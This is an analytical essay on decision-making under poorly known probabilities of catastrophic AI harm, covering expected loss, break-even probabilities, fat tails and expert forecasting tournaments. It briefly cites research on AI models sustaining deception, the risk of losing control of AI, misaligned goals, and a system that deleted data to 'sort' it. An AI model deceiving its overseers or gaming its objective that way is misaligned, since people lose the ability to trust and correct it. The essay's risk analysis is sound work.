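# Catastrophic AI risks with poorly known probabilities: how to decide and what to report

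## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Some decisions about artificial intelligence involve a risk of catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate reliably. Companies decide whether to release AI systems, and governments decide how to regulate them, while some experts warn that these systems could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. No AI system has yet caused deaths on a catastrophic scale, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes the evidence on emerging AI risks as uneven: robust for harms from AI-generated media or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and much thinner elsewhere. Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to a summary of the report by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

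*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) describes a policymaker who hears from some experts that a new technology could be catastrophic, while others doubt that disaster is even possible. She must decide whether to propose nothing, a total ban, or safety limits, and if limits, which ones. Phillips-Robins observes that a common response is to ignore the problem. A policymaker who does this is still making a choice, because doing nothing is one of the options.

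The word "catastrophe" must be defined before anyone can estimate its probability. Here it means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, and the death of everyone is called extinction. Other definitions differ enormously. Phillips-Robins reserves "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A broad definition can make the estimated probability much higher. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion, with no deaths, would have met the survey's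 definition, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

### Expected loss and where its probability comes from

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5 million has an expected loss of $5,000. A precaution that lowers the probability lowers the expected loss in proportion, and that reduction is its expected benefit. The break-even probability is the probability of harm at which that benefit equals the precaution's cost.

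The probability in this product is often a product itself. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, takes up a formula from earlier work by Srivastava and Sah and writes the expected loss from a technical failure as

expected loss = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

Here A is the AI system as someone has configured it, F is a failure, H is harm and S is the severity of the harm. The formula multiplies the chance that the system fails by the chance that a failure leads to harm, and then by the average severity when it does. Each factor needs its own evidence. Tests under stated operating conditions help estimate how often the system fails, but to find out whether the safeguards would contain a failure, somebody has to provoke failures and watch what happens. The formula leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, as when a person misuses a system that works as its makers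 intended.

For familiar events, the obvious source of a probability is a base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in comparable cases. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse.) The past cases an analyst chooses as comparable are called the reference class, and the choice can determine the resulting probability. Lohn describes two groups of forecasters whose probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. Both groups argued from the past, but the worried group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly.

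### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability combines two kinds of uncertainty, and uses a die to distinguish them. An observer has seen only three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. What is the chance of rolling a star?

One of the die's three visible faces has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. The other two have none, so as many as four of the six faces could have stars, or 4/6. An observer who wants a single best estimate might answer 1/3, the share of visible faces with stars. Lohn uses the terms Belief for the 1/6 and Plausibility for the 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance about the hidden faces, and it would close if the observer turned the die over. The next roll would still be random. Risk analysts call this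 randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty.

The answer of 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If each hidden face is instead as likely to have a star as not, the die has two and a half stars on average, and the estimate rises to 5/12, or about 42%. Nothing the observer has seen favours one assumption over the other. Without any such assumption, the observer can defend only the plausible range, which is the span of probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. For this die, it runs from 1/6 to 4/6.

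Lohn argues that ignorance is the dominant form of uncertainty in AI risk. Researchers have some evidence that AI models, once deceptive, keep up the deception 85% of the time. That figure describes uncertainty like that of a die roll, but experts are still ignorant of when a model would begin to deceive and how society would respond.

The die is also a simpler case than AI because everyone knows it has six faces, so the range has definite limits. Jackson and colleagues write that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system may fail, but that this cannot be done for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings. The plausible range for an AI catastrophe is therefore also a judgement, and careful people may disagree about its limits.

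A weak estimate is a probability that rests on so little direct evidence that informed people can differ about it by a factor of ten or more. The estimate for the half-seen die is not weak by this standard, because its highest and lowest possible values differ by only a factor of four.

### Low estimates and well-supported ones

An estimate can be low without being well supported. Here, "confidence" means how well supported an estimate is, whether it is high or low. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* in February 2026 that rates four kinds of catastrophic risk in words. It called the risk from automated research "very low". Its rating for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which gives the level of risk and the confidence in that estimate separately.

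METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on automated research, where Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the original evidence alone, METR would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the rating because further evidence had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

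A developer can also become less confident in its risk assessments as its tests become less informative. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the same document, the company said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

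### Inference distance

"Inference distance" is a descriptive label, not a standard technical term, for the number and weakness of the steps between what someone has observed and the outcome they are estimating. An engineer who tests a thousand valves to predict how often the next thousand will stick has one short step to take. An evaluator who finds that an AI model answers difficult questions about viruses has many more steps to take to estimate the chance of a million deaths. The evaluator needs a probability for each of the following: somebody wants to cause those deaths, gets past the model's safeguards, receives help that they could not have found elsewhere, succeeds at the laboratory work, and releases something that spreads despite the public health response. The test of the model doesn't provide any of these probabilities.

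The closest published idea is Jackson and colleagues' "epistemological distance" between a hazard, such as a model's latent ability, and the realised harm. They propose bridging it by modelling the causal steps in between. They also warn that capability tests do not directly measure risk, because they show whether an ability exists, not how probable or severe the resulting harm would be. People differ in how much they trust a long chain of steps. In the dispute Lohn describes, the worried forecasters were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful.

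### Three ways of rounding to zero

Rounding to zero means treating a possible outcome as if it could not happen. Institutions do this by setting a threshold, making an assumption, or saying nothing.

A threshold of neglect, which lawyers and regulators call a "de minimis" threshold, is a fixed probability below which a decision-maker ignores a risk. The American standards for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain contain one, which was still in force in August 2026 according to the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations. In assessing the site's safety, the Department of Energy must leave out "very unlikely" events, those with an estimated chance of less than one in 100 million per year. Because this is a yearly chance, an event just at the threshold has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in the 10,000 years after disposal. Applying such a threshold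 requires an estimate of the probability, which critics can dispute.

An analysis that assumes "no release" or "no accident" treats that risk as zero. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made such an assumption, as Justice O'Connor (1983) recounts in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*. The Commission kept a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, which officials had to use when they licensed a power plant. In 1977 it wrote into the table that the most dangerous waste would stay buried and so would have no effect on the environment. It kept this "zero release" assumption in 1979, while admitting that water might enter the repository, dissolve the waste and carry it out. The Supreme Court let the assumption stand, partly because the Commission had deliberately overstated other releases in the same table.

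The 1974 version of that table is an example of silence. It had no figure for the long-term effects of storing the waste, because the Commission's staff believed that someone would develop the technology to isolate it. For an official deciding on a licence, the blank had much the same effect as the explicit zero of 1977, but a reader could see the zero and object to it. Silence is common in the analysis of catastrophic risk. Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022 that no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile general AI, and that some of the climate models behind federal policy did not consider extreme warming.

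AI developers' safety policies can also omit probabilities, though in a more limited way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. The developer had defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had attached no probability to it. The developer does plan for this harm, so it is not rounding the probability to zero, but an outsider cannot tell how large a chance of the harm it would accept.

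### The release example

In this invented example, an AI developer is about to release a new model. It could first spend $200 million on a safety programme that would halve the chance of an accident killing one million people. The developer values each life at $10 million, so it counts the accident as a $10 trillion loss. Its best guess is that the release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the accident, but the plausible range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

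This is a weak estimate by a wide margin, because the top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom. The best guess is a hundred times the lowest figure and a hundredth of the highest. Without the programme, the expected loss is $1 billion at the best guess and $100 billion at the top of the range. At the bottom it is $10 million, far less than the programme costs. A real developer would also be unsure what the programme would cost and how much good it would do, but the example fixes those figures so that only the probability is in doubt.

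There are five views on what the developer should do:

- Act on the best available probability: multiply 1 in 10,000 by the size of the loss, and compare what the programme would save with what it costs.
- Leave the estimate out, because a number this unreliable should carry no weight in policy, and decide on grounds that people can check.
- Treat small probabilities as zero, by setting a threshold and disregarding the accident if its probability falls below it.
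- Guard against the worst plausible case, by choosing the option whose worst outcome, among those the evidence leaves open, is the least bad.
- Let the size of the harm decide how closely to look, so that a possible million deaths calls for a searching examination of the 1 in 10,000 before anyone relies on it.

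## Acting on the best available probability

On this view, a decision-maker should use a poorly supported probability in the same way as a well-supported one. In the release example, the expected loss is $1 billion at the best guess of 1 in 10,000, so halving the risk is worth $500 million. The safety programme costs $200 million, so the developer should pay for it.

The arithmetic is undisputed, but other informed people could put the probability a hundred times higher or lower than 1 in 10,000. Defenders of this view can accept that the figure may be unreliable. They argue that the developer will act on some probability whether or not it writes one down, and that it can at least improve a figure it has written down.

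### The probabilities that choices imply

Phillips-Robins takes the first part of this argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, even when they decline to do so. Someone may insist that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, yet still go to work as usual. If they thought the chance was more than negligible, they would stay at home.

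The commuter's choice only puts a ceiling on the probability they are acting on, since they would travel at one in a million and also at one in a billion. Similarly, if the developer skips the programme because of the cost, it acts as if the chance of the accident were below the break-even probability, which here is 1 in 25,000. If it pays, it acts as if the chance were higher. The developer can't avoid this choice, because the model will be released either with the programme or without it.

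The strongest argument for acting on the best available probability is that a policymaker, unlike someone offered a bet, can't decline to choose. An agency that waits for better evidence before regulating is betting, for now, that the regulation would cost more than it is worth.

The second argument is that people whose implied probabilities are inconsistent can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose somebody will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an AI model passes a safety test, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the model fails. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes in $1.20 and pays out $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether the model passes or fails. The buyer has acted on a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing, which add up to more than 100%. According to this argument, a rational person has to keep track of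 their probabilities and make them consistent to avoid such losses.

The Dutch book argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of any bet. Many commentators find this far-fetched, and Phillips-Robins admits that a natural response to bets on outlandish events is to decline them. The reply is that policymakers can't decline, and that if they choose wrongly, "reality will make a book against them". This stretches the idea too far, because a Dutch book is a certain loss, whereas a policymaker who misjudges a catastrophe loses only in some of the possible outcomes. Coherence is also easy to achieve. A developer can give the accident a 1 in a million chance or a 1 in 100 chance and be coherent either way, as long as it gives "no accident" the remaining probability. The Dutch book argument gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

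Some critics accept that people can be induced to state probabilities but see no reason to take the numbers seriously. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule think that such numbers have no credible justification. The political theorist Jon Elster remarked that one could get a political scientist to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but questioned whether anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that since people can't avoid estimates of some kind, the remedy for bad ones is better ones, and that intuitive rules of caution are open to the same biases. Elster's example also leaves out what makes the developer's problem hard, which is having to decide now whether to release a model, since no decision today depends on Norwegian politics in the year 3000.

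### Building the number from parts

If the developer must act on a number, it should have reasons for choosing that number. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, set out where such reasons could come from. He was answering two computer scientists who thought human extinction caused by AI so unlike any earlier event that history was no guide to its probability. Tokson replied that most extinction scenarios have three parts, and that each part has precedents:

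- For the development of AI that is more capable than humans in general, a forecaster can look at the narrow fields where machines already exceed people, such as chess and Go, and at how fast AI has improved.
- For the failure to align that AI with human goals, there are systems that have already gone wrong, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and found that the quickest way was to delete it. Corporations and human agents also often fail to serve the people they work for.
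- For the extinction of the less capable species, there is the record of invasive animals and of humans themselves. Since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

The forecaster then multiplies the three probabilities. Each must be conditional on the parts before it, so the second is the chance of misalignment given that somebody has built the supercapable AI.

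Tokson shows that an estimate can be based on precedents, but not that it would be a good one. If the precedents leave each of the three parts anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product could be as low as 1 in 1,000 or as high as 73%. Tokson recommends a precautionary strategy based on the worst outcome of each policy, rather than multiplying the estimated probability by the size of the loss.

### Which side of the line

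Break-even analysis makes a weak estimate easier to use, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above a threshold. In the release example, a probability of 1 in 25,000 gives an expected loss of $400 million, and halving that loss saves exactly what the programme costs. The developer therefore only has to judge whether the risk is above 1 in 25,000, and doesn't have to defend the specific estimate of 1 in 10,000. Two advisers who put the risk at 1 in 500 and 1 in 20,000 disagree by a factor of 40, but both should vote for the programme because both estimates are above the break-even point.

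How much this helps depends on where the break-even probability falls relative to the plausible range. If the programme cost $2 million, the break-even probability would be 1 in 2.5 million, which is below the whole range, so the programme would be worth funding at any plausible probability. At $200 million, the break-even probability falls within the range, and the best guess is only two and a half times higher, so an adviser who favoured 1 in 100,000 would vote no.

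For a short time, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) advised American regulators to use this method for catastrophes. The advice appeared in *Circular A-4* (2023), its guidance to federal agencies on cost-benefit analysis. When an agency could estimate the harm from a catastrophic event but not how much a regulation would change the event's probability, OMB suggested working out how large that change would have to be for the regulation's benefits to match its costs.

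If two quantities are unknown, an agency could plot a curve of all the combinations that break even. The developer would need such a curve if it also doubted that the programme would halve the risk. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the programme pays for itself if it cuts the risk by at least 20%, while at 1 in 1,000 a cut of 2% is enough.

OMB also told agencies not to leave out an effect simply because their estimate of it was highly uncertain, reasoning that an estimate from the available evidence is often more accurate than assuming the effect won't occur. It added that agencies should be particularly careful in interpreting highly speculative effects. In a comment on the draft, the legal institute LawAI (2023) had asked OMB to say explicitly that potential catastrophic and existential threats count as important effects even when their likelihood is very low.

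The 2023 circular is no longer in force. It had applied to proposed regulations for less than a year when President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) on January 31, ordering OMB to revoke it. OMB did so that February and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A year later, Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, still argued for an update in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

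### The mean and the median

To calculate an expected loss, a decision-maker who is unsure which of several probabilities is correct should use their average, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. For example, if the chance of an accident is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 50, the average is 1 in 100. The developer's best guess of 1 in 10,000 is the wrong figure for this calculation because it is the middle of the plausible range, counted in tenfold steps, rather than the weighted average.

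The average depends on how the developer spreads its belief over the range. One natural assumption is a log-uniform distribution, which makes every tenfold step equally likely. There are four such steps between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, so each has a 25% chance of containing the true probability. The median is then 1 in 10,000. For a range that runs from a to b, the mean is

mean = (b − a) / ln(b / a)

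which here is 0.009999 / 9.21, or about 1 in 920. That is roughly eleven times the median, and it raises the programme's expected benefit from $500 million to $5.4 billion. Almost all of the increase comes from the top of the range:

| Where the true probability lies | Chance that it lies there | Average probability within the step | Contribution to the expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 1 in 256,000 | $5 million |
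| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 1 in 25,600 | $49 million |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 1 in 2,560 | $489 million |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 25% | 1 in 256 | $4.9 billion |

On the same assumption, there is a 40% chance that the true probability is below the break-even point, in which case the programme costs more than it is worth. The developer should still pay for it, because the programme is worth so much if the true probability is near the top of the range.

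The bottom of the range hardly matters. If the developer lowered it from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the median would drop to about 1 in 316,000, far below the break-even line, but the mean would fall only to about 1 in 1,600. Getting the mean below the line would require lowering the top of the range from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,600. Anyone arguing against the programme should therefore explain what rules out the higher probabilities, because showing that the risk might be tiny does little to support their case.

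This result seems suspicious because ignorance alone can justify more spending. A developer that knows less will have a wider range, and if the range widens upwards, the mean rises. Phillips-Robins describes an opposing consideration. An evaluator usually has a prior, meaning a general expectation of what actions of a certain kind achieve, and should give it more weight when a specific estimate is noisier. In some models, a sufficiently noisy estimate loses credibility so fast as the claimed payoff grows that the policy's expected value falls.

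Whether this lowers the 1 in 920 depends on where the range came from. If the 1 in 100 came from one adviser's model, the developer should combine it with everything else it knows before averaging. If the range already reflects everything the developer knows, a further discount would count the same doubt twice.

### Losses with no clear upper limit

The accident in the release example kills exactly one million people. A real accident could kill more, and the expected number of deaths then depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least a million deaths, and the toll cannot exceed the world's population of eight billion. If the toll is fixed at a million, the expected number of deaths is 100. If the chance falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in the toll, the expected number is about 200. If the chance falls only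 tenfold each time, the expected number is about 1,000. If it falls by a factor of about three, the expected number is nearly 18,000, and half of that comes from a chance of less than one in 800,000 that everybody dies.

A distribution has a "fat tail" if extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. Stock prices are one example. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, while the expected record under a bell curve with the same mean and spread would be about 16%.

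The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that fat tails could break cost-benefit analysis altogether. His subject was climate change. His "dismal theorem" starts from the usual assumption that people are averse to risk, so that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them when they have less. If C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, the extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. That value grows without limit as C approaches zero. Weitzman then asked how much consumption people would give up now for one guaranteed unit in the future. The answer is

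E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where y is the logarithm of C, f(y) is its probability density and β is a discount for time. Catastrophes are the large negative values of y, and as y falls the term e^(−ηy) rises exponentially. If f(y) is a bell curve with a known spread, it shrinks faster than the exponential grows, and the total is finite. But nobody knows the spread. People have to infer it from a finite number of observations, hardly any of which are catastrophes, and allowing for that uncertainty fattens the tail. The density then shrinks too slowly to offset the exponential, and the total is infinite.

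More exactly, Conte and Kelly (2021) explain in *Understanding the Improbable* that the result is a limit, with the amount approaching infinity as the value that people set on avoiding death increases. Taken literally, it implies that society should spend almost everything it has to prevent the catastrophe. Weitzman drew the more modest conclusion that cost-benefit analysis would rarely give precise answers about such risks, because the answers would be too sensitive to the value of a life. He also argued against dismissing tiny probabilities as too speculative, because, other things being equal, the more speculative they are, the less a risk-averse person can ignore them.

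Most critics dispute the infinity. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argued that it makes little sense to give an extra unit of consumption unlimited value, and that once this value is limited, fat tails no longer imply giving up nearly all of GDP. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed with Weitzman that the choice of distribution is important, but found that the theorem's conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem with three climate-economy models. Two didn't support it and the third did at low discount rates, but they could not reject it in their meta-analysis. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities.

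The critics are right to reject the infinity, since humanity can't lose more consumption than it would through extinction. But Phillips-Robins points out that with a finite limit, the answer still depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. The jurist Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. If the accident in the release example would cause extinction, using that figure would lower the break-even probability from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 1.5 million, and many other estimates are far higher. With a large enough loss, almost any probability above zero would justify the programme, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

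### False precision

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think that anyone who gives probabilities for catastrophic pandemics or "our subjection to robots" is misleading themselves and others. The figure of 1 in 920 shows why one might agree, because it looks like a measurement but depends on the assumption that each tenfold step is equally likely. If the developer instead treated all probabilities in the range as equally likely, the mean would be about 1 in 200. The developer's evidence fixes the ends of the range and is consistent with both assumptions.

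The choice of assumption doesn't affect the decision on a $200 million programme, because both means are far above the break-even probability. If the programme cost $10 billion and did the same good, the break-even probability would be 1 in 500, which lies between the two means. The developer would then pay under one assumption and refuse under the other, with no evidence to choose between them. The charge of false precision is therefore serious when the two means fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability, and otherwise mostly a matter of presentation.

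OMB warned that an estimate usually can't be more precise than its most uncertain component, and asked agencies to state any assumption their analysis implied about a distribution. A developer that followed this advice would report "very roughly 1 in 1,000, if each tenfold step is equally likely".

Phillips-Robins goes further, conceding that for extreme risks cost-benefit analysis is only a starting point and its results only suggest which direction policy should take. When those results rest on a low probability of an enormous loss, the policymaker also needs a plausible case in words. In the release example, the developer would have to describe how the accident could happen and how the programme would prevent it. If it couldn't do so convincingly, it should distrust the $5.4 billion figure. This is sensible advice, but it means policymakers can no longer decide from the number alone, and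 Phillips-Robins doesn't say how persuasive the case in words has to be.

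## Leaving unreliable estimates out of policy

Phillips-Robins wants policymakers to improve their weak estimates and keep using them, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should leave such estimates out of policy. Their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on their site AI as Normal Technology, deals with the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to forecasting this as an academic activity, and they accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

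The objection would apply to a regulator deciding whether to make the developer in the release example pay for the $200 million safety programme, but not to the developer itself, which is a private decision-maker spending its own money. If the regulator's reason was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, the developer could ask where that number came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the regulator would have no good answer.

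### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Past cases are a good basis for estimating risk in car insurance, where the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as comparable. They are less useful for political events such as a country leaving the eurozone, which an analyst could class as a failed negotiation or as a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters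 are mainly unsure about. They admit that AI differs from the other cases in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

Theory helps scientists estimate the risk from large asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event, whereas the risk from AI depends on technological progress and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would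 lose control of the AI.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the most careful exercise of this kind, and found speculation instead of the quantitative models they had hoped for. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The same criticism applies to Tokson's method of multiplying three probabilities, because someone still has to judge how much weight to give each precedent.

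### Who has to justify what

An unjustified estimate is a bigger problem when a government relies on it than when a company does, because governments can coerce people. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from open models would lose those benefits, and the government would have to persuade them to accept the loss because of a speculative risk.

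The principle also explains why they examine only the reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk. They argue that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. They grant that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside, mainly because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and partly because they find these reasons less persuasive. They say the burden of proof is asymmetric. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people used them to justify restrictions.

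This is a defensible rule about coercion, but it can't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. The regulator's choice also affects the million people who would die in the accident, not just the developer. They too could reasonably reject the belief used to justify exposing them to that risk.

### Why a good track record might not help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. On their view, a good track record is therefore little reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of such a risk when the forecaster can't explain it.

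Two scoring rules are common. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster, F, knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another, G, also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, so G's forecast for a 1 in a million event is ten thousand times too high. They forecast different sets of events, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts must each of them make before F has a 95% chance of having the better score?

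G's forecasts are wrong only for events with a true probability below 1%, which is one event in a hundred, and even there they are off by less than one percentage point. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average lead over all events works out at about

log score: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 = 0.00000033

Luck obscures this lead, because the outcome of an event with a 50% chance moves a score far more than G's error does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts typically strays from its expected value by about √(0.1/N). F's lead is visible only when this deviation is much smaller than the lead. The number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the log score, which gives a hundred million here, and as 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives a trillion. These are orders of magnitude, and the full calculation gives figures about twenty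 times higher for the log score and a few times higher for the Brier score.

The result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart under either rule. If all the questions were about rare events, even fewer would be enough. Someone who gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance implies only a 5% chance that none will happen, so if none does, the forecasts look too high.

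Systematic overestimation of such risks could be detected with a few hundred comparable rare events whose outcomes were known within a few years. Nobody has such a set for AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable" is correct in practice, though too strong as a general claim.

They add that the log score penalizes the opposite mistake without limit, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover. An unsure forecaster therefore has reason to report something near the top of their range. More precisely, they explain in a note that the rule rewards reporting the mean of one's beliefs, though the median may be closer to what people think of as a true belief. But an expected-loss calculation needs the mean, so the incentive doesn't distort estimates used for that purpose.

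### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and competing for prizes for persuasive written reasons.

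The tournament counted it as extinction if AI reduced the population below 5,000, and as a catastrophe if more than 10% of people died within five years. That second threshold is about 800 million deaths, far above the million used for "catastrophe" elsewhere here. The median forecasts were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
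| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' 3% is the median of only 29 people's estimates. Members of each group also disagreed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to tell from zero on the tournament's graph. Months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

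Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so the organisers rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best were less worried. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's answers, which may only mean that they are a small group who talk to each other a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing will anchor on the published medians.

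Selection bias may also have raised the experts' figure. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI is common in that movement. These percentages come from the tournament's report, as quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this bias in both groups, but judging by these percentages, it is mostly a reason to distrust the experts' figure.

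### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

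This result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because trained forecasters had beaten subject experts in earlier research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts a similar result from an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters and machine learning researchers both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low.

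However, the institute found experts and superforecasters almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The experts were further off on the 2024 price of green hydrogen, expecting $3.50 per kilogram when superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

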